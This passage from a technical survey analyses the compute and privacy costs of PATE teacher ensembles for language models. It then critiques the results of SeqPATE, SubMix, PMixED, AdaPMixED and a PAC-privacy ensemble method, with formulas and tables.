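Adapters save much less on training than on storage. Training an adapter still requires running each token through the whole base model and carrying the error signal back through it. Only the gradients for the frozen weights can be skipped, which reduces the operations per weight from six to about four per token. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) compares 16 adapters sharing one image model with 16 separate models. The adapter version had about one-fourteenth as many weights, used about one-ninth of the memory for predictions, and made predictions more than five times as fast, but it took about as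 long to train.

### Labelling the public text

Labelling costs more as the number of teachers grows, because every teacher has to read all the public text. Making predictions takes about two operations per weight for each token, so the total for Q public tokens is

2 × n × P × Q.

In the worked example, this comes to 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, as many as training one model on 0.8 billion tokens and nearly three times as many as training the teachers. In general, labelling takes more compute than training when n × Q is greater than 3 × D × E, so it accounts for most of the compute when the ensemble is large and the private dataset is small.

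The privacy budget will usually run out long before the company can use 10 million labels. With GNMax and noise of σ = 40, the worst-case ε is about 6 for 1,000 answers. The worst-case loss depends on the number of answers divided by σ², so 10 million answers at the same ε would require σ = 4,000. To offset the extra noise, the gaps between vote counts would have to be 100 times as wide, which would take about 25,000 teachers instead of 250.

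Tian and colleagues found that 500 to 1,000 labelled sentences were enough to train their student. Each sentence had at most 40 tokens, so together they had at most 40,000. The 250 teachers in the worked example could process that much text in about six minutes.

Labelling is much slower if the teachers also have to write the text, because they must all vote on each token before starting the next. Both Tian and colleagues and Hu, Habernal and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Natural Language Models*, say this uses a lot of computing and privacy budget.

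The delay comes largely from reading weights from memory, because the GPU has to read every teacher's weights to produce each token. Even if a GPU could hold 2,000 complete copies of the 7-billion-weight model, it would have to read 28 TB per token, which takes more than nine seconds at 3 TB a second. With adapters on a shared base, it reads about 94 GB in about 0.03 seconds, and the arithmetic for 2,000 predictions takes about 0.07 seconds. A paragraph of 100 tokens would then take around ten seconds instead of more than 15 minutes. SeqPATE avoids rereading the weights for each token by having a public model write the sentences first, so each teacher can process a whole sentence at once.

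### Tuning and running the ensemble

Teachers can normally share settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes, because they do the same task on similar amounts of data. Ponomareva and colleagues are right that each teacher could have its own settings, but tuning every teacher separately with 20 trial settings would multiply the training compute by 20. Trying 20 settings on only five of the 250 teachers would take 100 short training runs, or 40% of the compute needed to train the full ensemble once.

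Sharing settings in this way creates a privacy problem. If the company tunes on five teachers' private data and then uses the best settings for all 250, a record in one of those five parts can influence every teacher. That record could then change many votes, but the privacy analysis assumes it can change only one. Tian and colleagues avoided this leak by tuning on public text. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani gave all 128 adapters the same settings and a fixed number of passes, so that no adapter's own data could affect its settings.

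PATE adds its noise after the teachers have finished training, so trying a different noise level does not require new teachers, whereas with DP-SGD it means training the model again. Flemings and colleagues similarly say that their method lets the data holder adjust the ensemble size and the share of models that answer each query without retraining.

Managing thousands of training runs also takes some engineering. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may look complex but say a simple script can run all 2,000 teachers automatically. Loading a larger model, such as one of 14 GB, 2,000 times from a disk that reads 2 GB a second takes almost four hours. Adapters avoid this reloading because the base model can stay in memory while the script swaps one small set of weights for another.

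### Why a few teachers are not enough

Using fewer teachers would be the simplest way to reduce labelling work and storage, but the noise needed to hide one vote would stay the same, and with few teachers it is larger than the vote counts. The noise also does not depend on how many weights each teacher has. Tian and colleagues regard this as the main attraction of PATE for text generation, since DP-SGD has to add noise to the gradient of every weight it trains.

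A large vocabulary makes this worse, because every token gets its own draw of noise. At σ = 40, the largest of 50,000 draws is usually about 170 votes. The next table gives the chance that GNMax returns the teachers' answer when they are unanimous, which is the best case.

| Teachers, all voting the same way | Choosing among 10 labels | Choosing among 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 23% | under 0.1% |
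| 100 | 81% | 5% |
| 250 | over 99.9% | 97% |

An ensemble of 100 teachers, which works fairly well for classifying digits, would almost always return a random token. Even 250 teachers work only because they all agree, but ordinary text has many places where several next words are equally reasonable.

Reducing the noise along with the number of teachers would keep the answers accurate but greatly weaken privacy. With a tenth as many teachers and a tenth as much noise, the worst-case Rényi loss of each answer is 100 times as large, and ε for 1,000 answers rises from about 6 to about 116.

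SeqPATE narrows the list of candidate tokens, which helps, but it still benefits from a large ensemble. Tian and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. On the airline conversations at ε = 3, their student's perplexity was 19.28 with one teacher and 8.00 with 2,000. On the parliamentary text, it improved only from 34.55 with 200 teachers to 33.92 with 2,000, so a data holder could reasonably stop at 200 for that task.

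If larger teachers agree more often, the gap widens and fewer of them might be needed, but they cannot reduce the noise. Even if 25 excellent models all chose the same token out of 50,000, the ensemble would almost never return that token.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

The arithmetic so far has mostly concerned fine-tuning, in which every teacher starts from a model that has already been trained on the language. The claim that PATE is too expensive is more convincing for pre-training from scratch, although the main obstacle there is the amount of data per teacher rather than compute. By the rule above, 250 teachers that each pre-train once on their own part of the data take the same total compute as one model pre-trained on all of it. But each teacher has to learn the whole language from only 1/250 of the text.

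A published formula gives a sense of how much this matters. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted the results with

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / P^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

L is the model's loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct next token. Perplexity is e^L. The number 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few weights and too little data.

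For a model with 7 billion weights and 1 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.05. If the data holder divides the tokens among 250 teachers, each gets 4 billion. The data term rises from 0.18 to 0.84, and the loss becomes 2.71. Perplexity roughly doubles, from 7.8 to 15. By the same formula, a model with about 640 million weights could reach that loss with 13 billion tokens. Each teacher would therefore take as much computation to run as a large model but predict text about as well as one a tenth of its size.

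This is only an illustration. The fit describes single models trained on general text, not combined predictions, which are usually better than those of a typical member. The data holder could also train each teacher for several passes over its 4 billion tokens, which would take more computing. But giving each teacher as much text as the original model would be prohibitively expensive, because it would take 250 trillion tokens and 250 times the computing.

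Fine-tuning is less affected because the base model supplies the grammar and general knowledge. The teachers only have to learn what is distinctive about the private text, such as the way airline customers ask about flights. With 2,000 teachers, Tian and colleagues gave each one about 475 sentences from those conversations, far too few to learn English from, and the ensemble still improved the student. Flemings and colleagues expect that with too many models, each would have too little text to learn from, but they did not test at what number that happens.

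PATE's student needs public inputs, which also makes PATE awkward for pre-training. For a language model, these inputs are text, which already contains the correct next token at every position, so teachers don't need to label it. A data holder with enough public text for a student to learn a language could pre-train on that text directly. The private teachers are useful only for what the public text lacks, which again suggests using PATE for fine-tuning.

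Hu and colleagues reviewed about 70 papers on differentially private language processing. The privately pre-trained models they describe, versions of BERT and T5, were all trained with noisy gradients. Their examples of PATE for language start from GPT-2 or GPT-3 models that already had ordinary pre-training, and the GPT-3 teachers were prompts, which need no training. A search for newer work found no large language model pre-trained with PATE.

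### What the public base model leaves unprotected

Starting from a public model makes PATE practical, but the privacy guarantee does not cover the data that model was trained on. Flemings and colleagues point out that earlier researchers extracted personal information from GPT-2, whose training text came from the public internet. PATE does not remove such information, so a student that starts from the same public model may repeat a phone number the model memorised, even if the ε for the private data is very small.

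The same person's information may also be in both datasets. Suppose a patient's letter to a hospital is among the private records, and a copy leaked onto a website before the base model was trained. The noisy votes limit what the student learns from the hospital's copy, but not what the base model already learned from the website. An attacker who recovers the letter from the student has no reason to care which copy it came from, and the hospital may be blamed either way.

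Removing duplicates between the two datasets would help, but few data holders can search the text used to train a large commercial model. They can test the base model for memorised records before fine-tuning it, though the test can miss some. A base model pre-trained with noisy gradients would have its own privacy guarantee. The two privacy losses would then add up for a record in both datasets, so a base with ε = 2 and a student with ε = 3 would give that record a total ε of 5.

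## Training a text generator from many fine-tuned teachers

Even with 2,000 teachers, ordinary PATE voting works badly when each vote is for one of about 50,000 tokens. SeqPATE, a method by Tian and colleagues, changes both the queries sent to the teachers and the way their outputs are combined.

### Why ordinary voting works badly on text

Most unfinished sentences have several reasonable next words, whereas a handwritten digit has one right label. After "I would like to", an airline customer might continue with "book", "change", "cancel" or "fly". If 2,000 teachers divide their votes almost evenly among 20 such words, each word gets about 100 votes and the leading word may be ahead by only two or three, even though no teacher has made a mistake. *Hot PATE* (2023), which a later section covers, starts from the same conflict and treats varied answers as something to preserve.

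Voting also discards most of the information in the teachers' predictions. Suppose every teacher gives "book" a probability of 30%, "change" 28% and "cancel" 25%. All 2,000 then vote for "book", and the student is trained as if no other word were possible.

The number of queries is as serious a problem. Sentences in the SeqPATE experiments have up to 40 tokens, and the first four are given. Labelling every remaining token in 500 sentences could take 18,000 queries, compared with 500 queries for 500 images. If the teachers also had to write the sentences together, each noisy choice would become part of the next query, so one bad token could spoil the rest of the sentence.

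### How SeqPATE works

The task is to complete a sentence from its first four tokens. The private data consists of whole sentences, and the public data consists only of four-token openings, called prefixes. Training goes as follows:

1. The data holder fine-tunes a copy of GPT-2 on each part of the private text. These copies are the teachers.
2. The original GPT-2 completes each public prefix. From "I want to book", for example, it may write "I want to book a flight from Tokyo to Hawaii".
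3. The student, another copy of GPT-2, trains on these pseudo-sentences as a warm-up.
4. Each teacher reads the pseudo-sentences and gives its probabilities for the next token at every position.
5. At positions the student finds difficult, the aggregator averages the teachers' probabilities and adds noise.
6. The student learns from both the pseudo-sentences and the noisy averages.

The drawback of generating the text with a public model is that the teachers evaluate GPT-2's contexts, which may differ from anything a real customer would write.

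For a context c and a token v, the aggregator computes

p_agg(v | c) ∝ Σ_m p_m(v | c) + N(0, σ²),

where p_m is the distribution from teacher m. It sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. In the example above, the average keeps the 30%, 28% and 25% apart from the noise. (The paper's method section adds separate noise to each teacher's output, while its privacy analysis adds noise once to the sum. With the same σ and 2,000 teachers, the first version would be about 45 times as noisy. The calculations below use the second.)

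The student then discards unlikely tokens, keeping either its own k most likely candidates or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. This filter adds no privacy loss because the noise already covers the whole vocabulary and the student has been trained only on public text and noisy answers.

Tian and colleagues argue that the filter seldom removes good candidates, because the student's top 50 already included 94% of the correct tokens in the first ten training batches. But "correct" means the token GPT-2 had written in the pseudo-sentence. The figure therefore does not measure how often the filter removes the words the student is supposed to learn from the teachers, which are common in the private text but which GPT-2 would rarely use.

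To save queries, the student uses the teachers only where it ranks the pseudo-sentence's next token below a threshold, which Tian and colleagues set at fifth or tenth place. In their example about the flight to Hawaii, the student predicts "flight" and "Tokyo" well but needs the teachers for "Hawaii". Which tokens it queries also depends only on public text and earlier noisy answers.

The student minimises the loss

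L = Σ_(c,w) [ −log p_θ(w | c) + λ · KL(p_agg(· | c) ‖ p_θ(· | c)) ],

where w is the token that follows context c in the pseudo-sentence and p_θ is the student's distribution. The first term rewards the student for predicting the pseudo-sentence. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v)),

which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Tian and colleagues set λ to 20, so the teachers' answers count heavily. At positions where the student does not consult the teachers, only the first term applies.

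### What each answer costs in privacy

The privacy analysis starts from the sum of the teachers' distributions. Changing one record affects one teacher, whose distribution changes from x to x′. The sensitivity is the largest possible distance between the two sums:

Δ = ‖x − x′‖₂ = √( Σ_v (x_v − x′_v)² ).

Every probability is between 0 and 1, so (x_v − x′_v)² is at most |x_v − x′_v|, which is at most x_v + x′_v. Each distribution adds up to 1, so the sum under the root is at most 2 and Δ is at most √2. The distance reaches √2 when the teacher moves all its probability from one token to another.

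Changing one vote in GNMax changes two counts by one each, which is also a distance of √2. So in the worst case, releasing the whole noisy distribution causes no more privacy loss than the standard bound for releasing only the winning token. The student gets much more information from each query under the same worst-case bound.

SeqPATE gives up the lower privacy loss for clear votes. Its aggregator releases a noisy average, and changing one teacher always shifts that average slightly, however strongly the others agree. SeqPATE therefore uses ordinary accounting for Gaussian noise, which gives the same loss whether the teachers are unanimous or evenly divided. In return, its ε is an ordinary worst-case guarantee.

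A sequence of k answers with noise σ has the same guarantee as one answer with noise σ/√k. For one answer, the exact relation between ε and δ is

δ = Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw is below z. The experiments used ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁶, for which the formula requires σ to be about 1.54 times Δ. With Δ = √2 and k answers, this becomes

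σ ≈ 2.18 · √k.

This is the noise on the sum over M teachers. In their average, the noise on each token's probability has a standard deviation of 2.18 · √k / M.

| Token queries | 200 teachers | 2,000 teachers | 20,000 teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.011 | 0.0011 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.034 | 0.0034 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.011 |

Answering a hundred times as many queries with the same noise requires ten times as many teachers. At 10,000 queries, even with 2,000 teachers, the noise on every token is about as large as the probability of a fairly likely word.

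The filter keeps noise from dominating the distribution. At 1,000 queries and 2,000 teachers, setting negative values to zero leaves an average of about 0.014 of noise on each token whose true probability is close to zero. Over 50,000 tokens this adds up to nearly 700, while the real probabilities total 1. Over the filter's 50 candidates it adds up to at most about 0.7, so more than half of the rescaled distribution still comes from the teachers.

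The data holder should set k in advance and stop querying the teachers after k queries. Storing each noisy distribution for reuse also helps, because the published pseudocode adds the noise inside the training loop, and a second pass over the same sentence would count as new queries if it drew new noise.

### Results on two datasets

Tian and colleagues tested SeqPATE on airline customer-service conversations (AirDialog) and sentences from the European Parliament (Europarl). They used GPT-2 small for every model and 2,000 teachers by default. The table gives perplexity (lower is better), with ε = 3 for all the private methods.

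| Model | AirDialog | Europarl |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 63.16 | 57.40 |
| GPT-2 trained only on the pseudo-sentences | 19.39 | 45.40 |
| DP-SGD, batches of 32 | 17.49 | 37.31 |
| DP-SGD, batches of 2,048, plus pseudo-sentences | 11.17 | 35.77 |
| SeqPATE | 8.00 | 33.92 |
| GPT-2 trained on the private text without protection | 3.88 | 23.25 |

The stronger DP-SGD baseline uses ghost clipping, a 2022 technique that saves enough memory to allow much larger batches. SeqPATE clearly beats it on AirDialog but only narrowly on Europarl. On AirDialog, SeqPATE closes 55% of the gap in log perplexity between the model trained on pseudo-sentences and the one trained without privacy, while DP-SGD closes 34%. On Europarl, SeqPATE closes 44% and DP-SGD 36%.

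The completions were still poor. BLEU-4 scores a completion from 0 to 100 by the four-word sequences it shares with the real one. On AirDialog, SeqPATE scored 3.24, compared with 1.54 for the best DP-SGD model and 17.16 without privacy protection.

Much of the improvement over the original GPT-2 required no private sentences. Training GPT-2 on its own completions reduced its perplexity on AirDialog from 63.16 to 19.39, probably because the prefixes were the real openings of 40,000 sentences from the same dataset. Tian and colleagues found that without these pseudo-sentences, SeqPATE's perplexity doubled to 16.12, while DP-SGD's rose only to 12.05. A company without suitable public sentence openings could therefore do better with DP-SGD.

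The prefixes may also be a privacy risk. Tian and colleagues say they can hardly contain sensitive information, but one of their example prefixes is "I am Janet Miller". In a real system, the company would have to check the prefixes for names or write new prefixes.

### Which parts of the method matter

The next table shows what happened when Tian and colleagues removed one part of SeqPATE at a time.

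| Version | AirDialog | Europarl |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 8.00 | 33.92 |
| Teachers vote instead of averaging their probabilities | 11.96 | 39.19 |
| Student learns only the teachers' top token | 12.08 | 39.81 |
| Laplace noise instead of Gaussian | 9.54 | 35.31 |
| Student consults the teachers at every position | 9.37 | 34.10 |
| No loss on the pseudo-sentences after the warm-up | 8.11 | 33.81 |
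| All of these changes | 13.21 | 42.74 |

With voting, SeqPATE does worse than the best DP-SGD model on both datasets, so its lead depends on averaging. Learning only the top token hurts performance about as much, which suggests the lower-ranked tokens carry a good deal of the teachers' knowledge.

The filter works best when it keeps a moderate number of candidate words. On AirDialog, perplexity was 18.23 with one candidate, 12.47 with ten, 7.89 with 50 and 9.24 with 200. Keeping too few candidates removes useful words, while keeping too many lets in words that are likely only because of the noise. Keeping 50 was slightly better than the default 95% rule on both datasets.

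Tian and colleagues got better results with more teachers. The second column below applies the noise formula to an assumed 1,000 queries.

| Teachers | Noise on each probability | AirDialog | Europarl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 19.28 | 41.56 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 16.57 | 38.94 |
| 200 | 0.34 | 10.96 | 34.55 |
| 2,000 | 0.034 | 8.00 | 33.92 |

With one teacher, the student was hardly better on AirDialog than the model that had seen no private text, as expected given the noise. With ten teachers, perplexity fell by almost three points, which is harder to explain. Noise of 6.9 should completely hide probabilities that cannot exceed 1, and even a single query would add noise of 0.22.

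A footnote in the paper raises the same doubt by describing negative values in the noisy average as extremely rare with about 2,000 teachers. By the formula, the noise after only 500 queries would have a standard deviation of 0.024, and any candidate with a probability below that would turn negative at least 16% of the time. Either the experiments used less noise than the analysis requires, or some of the gain came from something other than the private text, such as smoothing from training on flatter distributions. The paper gives neither σ nor the number of token queries, which would help to show which explanation is right. The comparison at ε = 3 deserves some caution until someone repeats the experiment and reports both.

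SeqPATE also loses its advantage when privacy is weak, and above ε = 10 it did no better than the DP-SGD baselines. As ε grows, DP-SGD adds less noise and approaches ordinary fine-tuning on all the private text. SeqPATE's student still learns only from the teachers' outputs on public sentences, so it cannot match a model trained directly on the private data. Tian and colleagues recommend SeqPATE for cases that require strong privacy.

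### Protecting a phrase that occurs many times

When a privacy guarantee covers each sentence separately, its protection of a customer's name weakens in proportion to the number of times the name occurs. SeqPATE mostly avoids this by splitting the text among teachers by user, so that few teachers are trained on any one name. If ñ teachers were trained on it, the sensitivity is at most ñ√2.

AirDialog's private training set has 9,131 users. Tian and colleagues wanted each teacher to have about the same amount of text, so they split some users' text among several teachers. They assigned 8,824 users to one teacher, 263 to two, 41 to three, and 3 to four or more. The average was 1.04 teachers per user.

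The secret phrases were 6,705 full names, and the noise was set so that the average ε over all names was 3. With SeqPATE, ε ranged from 2.85 to 25.64, and 95.4% of names were at or below the average. With DP-SGD, it ranged from 0.12 to 731.58, so people with common names had practically no privacy guarantee.

The upper figure for SeqPATE seems too low. It is nine times 2.85, which suggests that Tian and colleagues multiplied ε by the number of teachers. Their Gaussian formula gives about 41 for nine teachers if δ stays at 10⁻⁶. The difference is small for most users. A name with ε = 3 in one teacher's data would have about 6.6 in two teachers' data and 10.6 in three, compared with 6 and 9 by multiplication.

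DP-SGD can do something similar by putting all of a user's sentences in the same batch, so the user affects one update in each pass over the data instead of many. The next table compares perplexity on AirDialog under these phrase guarantees.

| Method | Average ε = 3 | Average ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 16.75 | 16.49 |
| DP-SGD with each user in one batch | 13.42 | 10.56 |
| SeqPATE | 10.10 | 8.06 |

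SeqPATE still leads, but its perplexity at ε = 3 rises to 10.10, from 8.00 when it protected single sentences. The noise is only slightly larger, so most of the increase probably comes from each teacher learning from fewer customers. The comparison omits a natural baseline, a version of DP-SGD that limits the combined gradient of everything a user wrote. Brendan McMahan and colleagues had already trained language models with user-level privacy in 2018.

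Tian and colleagues counted how often the models produced users' names. The rate was 4.25% for the model trained without privacy. With ε = 3 for each sentence, it was 1.89% for DP-SGD and 0.21% for SeqPATE. When they set the average ε for names to 3 instead, DP-SGD's rate fell to 0.43% and SeqPATE's to 0.20%. They did not report the rate for a GPT-2 that had never seen the private text, so some of the 0.2% may be ordinary names that the model would have produced anyway.

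### The age of the evidence and later work

The SeqPATE experiments used GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and their strongest baseline used a DP-SGD technique from early 2022. Larger models might agree more closely or need fewer private examples, but the experiments cannot show whether larger models would also help DP-SGD. Tian and colleagues tested only short sentence completion and left translation and summarisation to future work.

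A search found no later method that trains a text-generating student from an ensemble of separately fine-tuned teachers. The review of PATE-based text generation in *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (2024) describes only SeqPATE. *Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (2025) divides private text generation into fine-tuning with DP-SGD and private prediction, and classes PATE's descendants as private prediction. Recent ensembles of fine-tuned models, such as the 128 adapters of Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, answer users directly instead of training a student.

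Wu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Large Language Model Customization as Service*, reran SeqPATE with Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion weights. They used it to generate training data for questions about tables, such as whether a passenger survived the Titanic. SeqPATE, like most of the private synthetic-data methods they tested, left accuracy close to that of the unmodified model. They describe their settings as those of the original SeqPATE paper, but they used ten teachers, while the original used 2,000 by default. With so few teachers, the result is weak evidence of how SeqPATE performs at its intended size.

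Tian also worked on *LLM-based Privacy Data Augmentation Guided by Knowledge Distillation with a Distribution Tutor* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which avoids the large vocabulary by having teachers choose between only two labels. GPT-3.5 wrote artificial medical notes, and teachers trained on real notes classified each artificial one by whether it looked real. About 20 teachers were enough to make the effect of the noise negligible. A student learned to make the same classification and selected notes for training a classifier of medical specialties.

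At ε = 4, that classifier was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 35.2% when the selector was trained with DP-SGD and 34.8% with GPT-3.5's notes and no private data. The gain also depended on a noisy count of how common each specialty was, which Song and colleagues released too. Without it, accuracy fell to 34.0%. With roughly 1,250 test notes, differences of two points could easily be chance.

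More recent work on private distillation of text generators uses a single teacher. *DP-OPD* (Khadem, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen GPT-2 Large that has never seen the private data as the teacher. A student about a tenth of its size generates continuations of private prompts, the teacher gives its probabilities for each token, and DP-SGD updates the student. The method needs no ensemble because the noise in these updates provides all the privacy protection. At ε = 2, the student's perplexity was 41.68 on Yelp reviews and 30.63 on patent abstracts, compared with 44.15 and 32.43 for an earlier method that trains on private synthetic text. Khadem and colleagues did not compare their method with SeqPATE, and they set δ to 1/N for N training records, well above the usual recommendation.

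## Answering from the ensemble directly, without a student

SeqPATE loses some of what the teachers learned when it trains the student. The data holder can avoid that loss by using the teachers to answer users directly. Users reach the teachers only through an interface that returns text, and the system applies privacy protection to each token before releasing it. Cynthia Dwork and Vitaly Feldman formalised this approach, called private prediction, in 2018.

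When the ensemble answers users directly, their prompts take the place of PATE's public inputs. This approach also suits companies that sell access to a model without releasing its weights. DP-SGD protects against an attacker who sees every noisy update during training, which is far more than these companies' customers can see.

Without a student, the data holder has to run the ensemble for as long as the service lasts, and every token it generates uses some of the privacy budget, whereas a student's output uses none. An ensemble with a budget of 1,024 tokens, a common setting in the tests below, runs out after two passages of 512 tokens. All users share that budget, because they could pool their answers.

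### SubMix

In *SUBMIX*, Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) built a system of this kind from copies of GPT-2. It limits how far private text can shift the model's predicted probabilities for each token. It adds no noise, relying instead on the randomness already involved in sampling a token from those probabilities.

1. The data holder divides the users among k parts, splits each part in half and fine-tunes one model on each half.
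2. For each new token, the system compares the two models in every pair. It mixes both with the public model and finds the largest private weight, λ, at which the two mixtures still differ by no more than a set amount.
3. The system averages these weights over all pairs. It uses the result to mix the fine-tuned models' average prediction with the public model's, and draws a token from the mixture.

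The two halves of a part have no users in common. If the model trained on one half has memorised a user's text, the model trained on the other half will usually predict something else, so λ falls and the public model gets more weight. When the two models agree, their prediction probably does not depend on any one user.

To track the privacy loss, the system recalculates its output probabilities with each part left out in turn. It measures how far these are from the original probabilities, using Rényi divergence, and subtracts the result from that part's budget. Once any part has used up its budget, the public model answers every later query alone.

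On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, SubMix reached a perplexity of 26.9 over 1,024 tokens. The public model scored 37.5 and an ordinary fine-tuned model scored 20.0, so SubMix kept 61% of the improvement from fine-tuning, though the paper's introduction gives nearly 75%. Ginart and colleagues also tried adding Laplace noise to the averaged probabilities and voting with GNMax, but neither method beat the public model, even for a single token.

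The privacy guarantee is weaker than the reported ε of 2 suggests. That figure is a Rényi loss at order 2, which converts to an ordinary ε of 13.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Like PATE's data-dependent bounds, it applies only to the dataset in use. It also leaves out what users learn from when the system switches to the public model. Ginart and colleagues show how to hide that moment by stopping at random, but this raises the Rényi loss from 2 to at least 8.9, or an ordinary ε of about 20.

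The definition also compares the ensemble with one that lacks a whole part, rather than one where a single user's text has changed. Ginart and colleagues prove a conversion between the two, but only for orders above 2, so it does not cover their main results.

Ginart and colleagues tested SubMix by fine-tuning GPT-2 on sentences that each contained a secret number of two to five digits. An attack got the ordinary model to reproduce at least 90% of the numbers. SubMix stopped the attack even with a Rényi loss of 100, which is too high for the formal guarantee to give meaningful protection. This is encouraging, but a stronger attack might succeed.

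### PMixED and the cost of a longer horizon

PMixED (Private Mixing of Ensemble Distributions), by Flemings and colleagues, replaces SubMix's guarantee with ordinary differential privacy. Each teacher is an adapter trained on a separate part of the private text. For every token, the system mixes each teacher's prediction with the public model's, giving the teacher's prediction the largest weight that keeps the mixture within a Rényi divergence ρ of the public prediction. It then averages the mixtures and samples a token from the result.

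Two predictions that are each within ρ of the public one are within 4ρ of each other. One teacher contributes only 1/N of the average, so the loss per token at order α is at most

ln( 1 + (e^(4(α−1)ρ) − 1) / N ) / (α − 1).

When ρ is small, the Rényi privacy loss per token is about 4ρ/N. If the data holder wants to serve T tokens with a total Rényi budget R, each token can use R/T, so ρ can be at most about N·R/(4T). Serving ten times as many tokens with the same budget therefore requires keeping every prediction ten times as close to the public model.

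Suppose the public model gives the word "book" a 10% chance, while all 80 teachers give it 50% and split the other 50% among the remaining words in the same proportions as the public model. The table applies the full formula with R = 2 at order 3 (an ε of about 7.8 after conversion).

| Tokens to serve | Weight on the private teachers | Chance of "book" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 14% |
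| 10,000 | 3.8% | 11.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4% | 10.2% |

With a million tokens to serve, the private training has almost no effect on the output. The data holder also has to choose T, the number of tokens to serve, before opening the service, when demand is hard to predict.

PMixED reduces the privacy loss by using a random selection of teachers for each token, since any one teacher is usually absent. Flemings and colleagues used 80 teachers and gave each a 3% chance of selection. On average, 2.4 teachers contribute to a token. About 9% of tokens have none, so the public model alone predicts them.

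With ε = 8 and a limit of 1,024 tokens, PMixED's perplexity on WikiText-103 was 31.95, about halfway between the public model's 38.63 and the 25.11 of a model fine-tuned without privacy. DP-SGD was about one point worse there and three points worse on One Billion Word, a collection of news text. PMixED's guarantee also covers all the text in a teacher's part of the data, while the DP-SGD baseline protected single records. But the DP-SGD model could answer indefinitely. Raising PMixED's limit to 8,192 tokens increased its perplexity by 1.6 points, which made it worse than DP-SGD on WikiText-103.

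PMixED's analysis also requires drawing tokens directly from the averaged probabilities. Common ways of improving generated text, such as sampling only from the most likely tokens, could leak more private information.

### Charging for the actual disagreement

In the "book" example, all 80 teachers make the same prediction, so removing one would not change the average, yet PMixED still deducts the worst-case privacy loss. Its successor, AdaPMixED, introduced in *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024), deducts only the loss that the actual predictions cause. It calculates how much the output probabilities would change without each teacher in turn and uses the largest result.

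This lets the teachers move much further from the public model. Over 9,728 tokens of WikiText-103, PMixED had a perplexity of 38.07 at ε = 4.40, while the new accounting gave 31.42 at ε = 0.96. Over 99,840 tokens, AdaPMixED's ε was 5.25 and its perplexity was about 2.5 points lower than DP-SGD's at ε = 8. At that length, PMixED did no better than the public model.

The two values of ε give different guarantees. AdaPMixED's is data-dependent, and Flemings and colleagues acknowledge that, as with PATE's, publishing it or checking it against a preset limit leaks information. There is no useful worst-case guarantee either, because at the published settings PMixED's formula allows a Rényi loss of about 14 for a single token. The loss also grows with use. At the rate measured on WikiText-103, a million tokens would bring ε to about 49.

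AdaPMixED also has a noisy check, modelled on PATE's, that is meant to send a query to the public model when the private and public predictions differ greatly. It seems to do this poorly. The check gives the private teachers a weight of 0.0001, so they can change a token's probability by at most that much, but the noise on each probability has a standard deviation of 0.01. The result must therefore depend almost entirely on the public prediction and chance. In the 9,728-token test, the check sent 1,026 tokens to the public model, which lowered ε from 0.960 to 0.924 and raised perplexity from 31.42 to 31.75.

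### Noise set by disagreement: PAC privacy

In September 2026, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani proposed a system that can serve a million tokens with little loss of accuracy, using PAC privacy instead of differential privacy. They trained 128 adapters for GPT-2 small, each on half of a collection of 2,048 WikiText-103 articles and 16 artificial test records, with each record going to exactly 64 adapters. The system picks one adapter at random as the real one and keeps its identity secret for as long as it serves tokens.

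For each token, the public model proposes 200 candidates and every adapter votes for one of them. Only the real adapter's vote counts towards the answer. The system uses the other votes to work out how the answer would have differed if another half of the data had been the real one, and sets the noise based on that difference. If all 128 adapters agree, the token reveals nothing about which of them is real, so the system releases it without noise. Otherwise, the system adds noise to the real adapter's vote and releases the highest-scoring of the tokens that received votes. It then updates its estimate of what an attacker could have worked out so far and uses this to set the noise for the next token.

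PAC privacy limits the mutual information between the secret choice and the released text, which measures how much the text tells an attacker about the choice. If each token may reveal at most b, then T tokens reveal at most bT. An attacker who starts with even odds on whether a record is in the real adapter's data can guess correctly with probability at most

1/2 + √(bT/2).

At b = 2⁻³² and T = 1,000,000, this is 51.08%.

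With that budget, the system predicted the next token correctly 42.44% of the time when each adapter voted for its most likely candidate. The public model scored 38.16% and a single adapter trained on all the articles scored 43.92%, so the system kept 74% of the gain from fine-tuning. Most of the loss came from training on half the data, and the loss from noise was too small to distinguish from chance.

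Always choosing the most likely token makes GPT-2 repeat itself, with or without privacy protection. The repetition also makes the adapters agree, so the measured privacy loss is misleadingly low. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani therefore also had the adapters pick tokens at random using the same random numbers, so that adapters with similar predictions usually made the same choice. The text became about as varied as human writing, and the system kept 84% of the fine-tuning gain.

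The noise did so little harm because the adapters agreed on 83% of tokens. When they disagreed, the noise was tens of thousands of times larger than a vote, so the system picked almost at random among the tokens that received votes. This hardly lowered accuracy, because in 70% of these cases no adapter had voted for the correct token, and in the rest the majority was often wrong. On a task where the adapters disagree more often and the majority is usually right, the same noise would lower accuracy more. The tests covered only one small model and one small collection of text.

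### What the 51% bound leaves out

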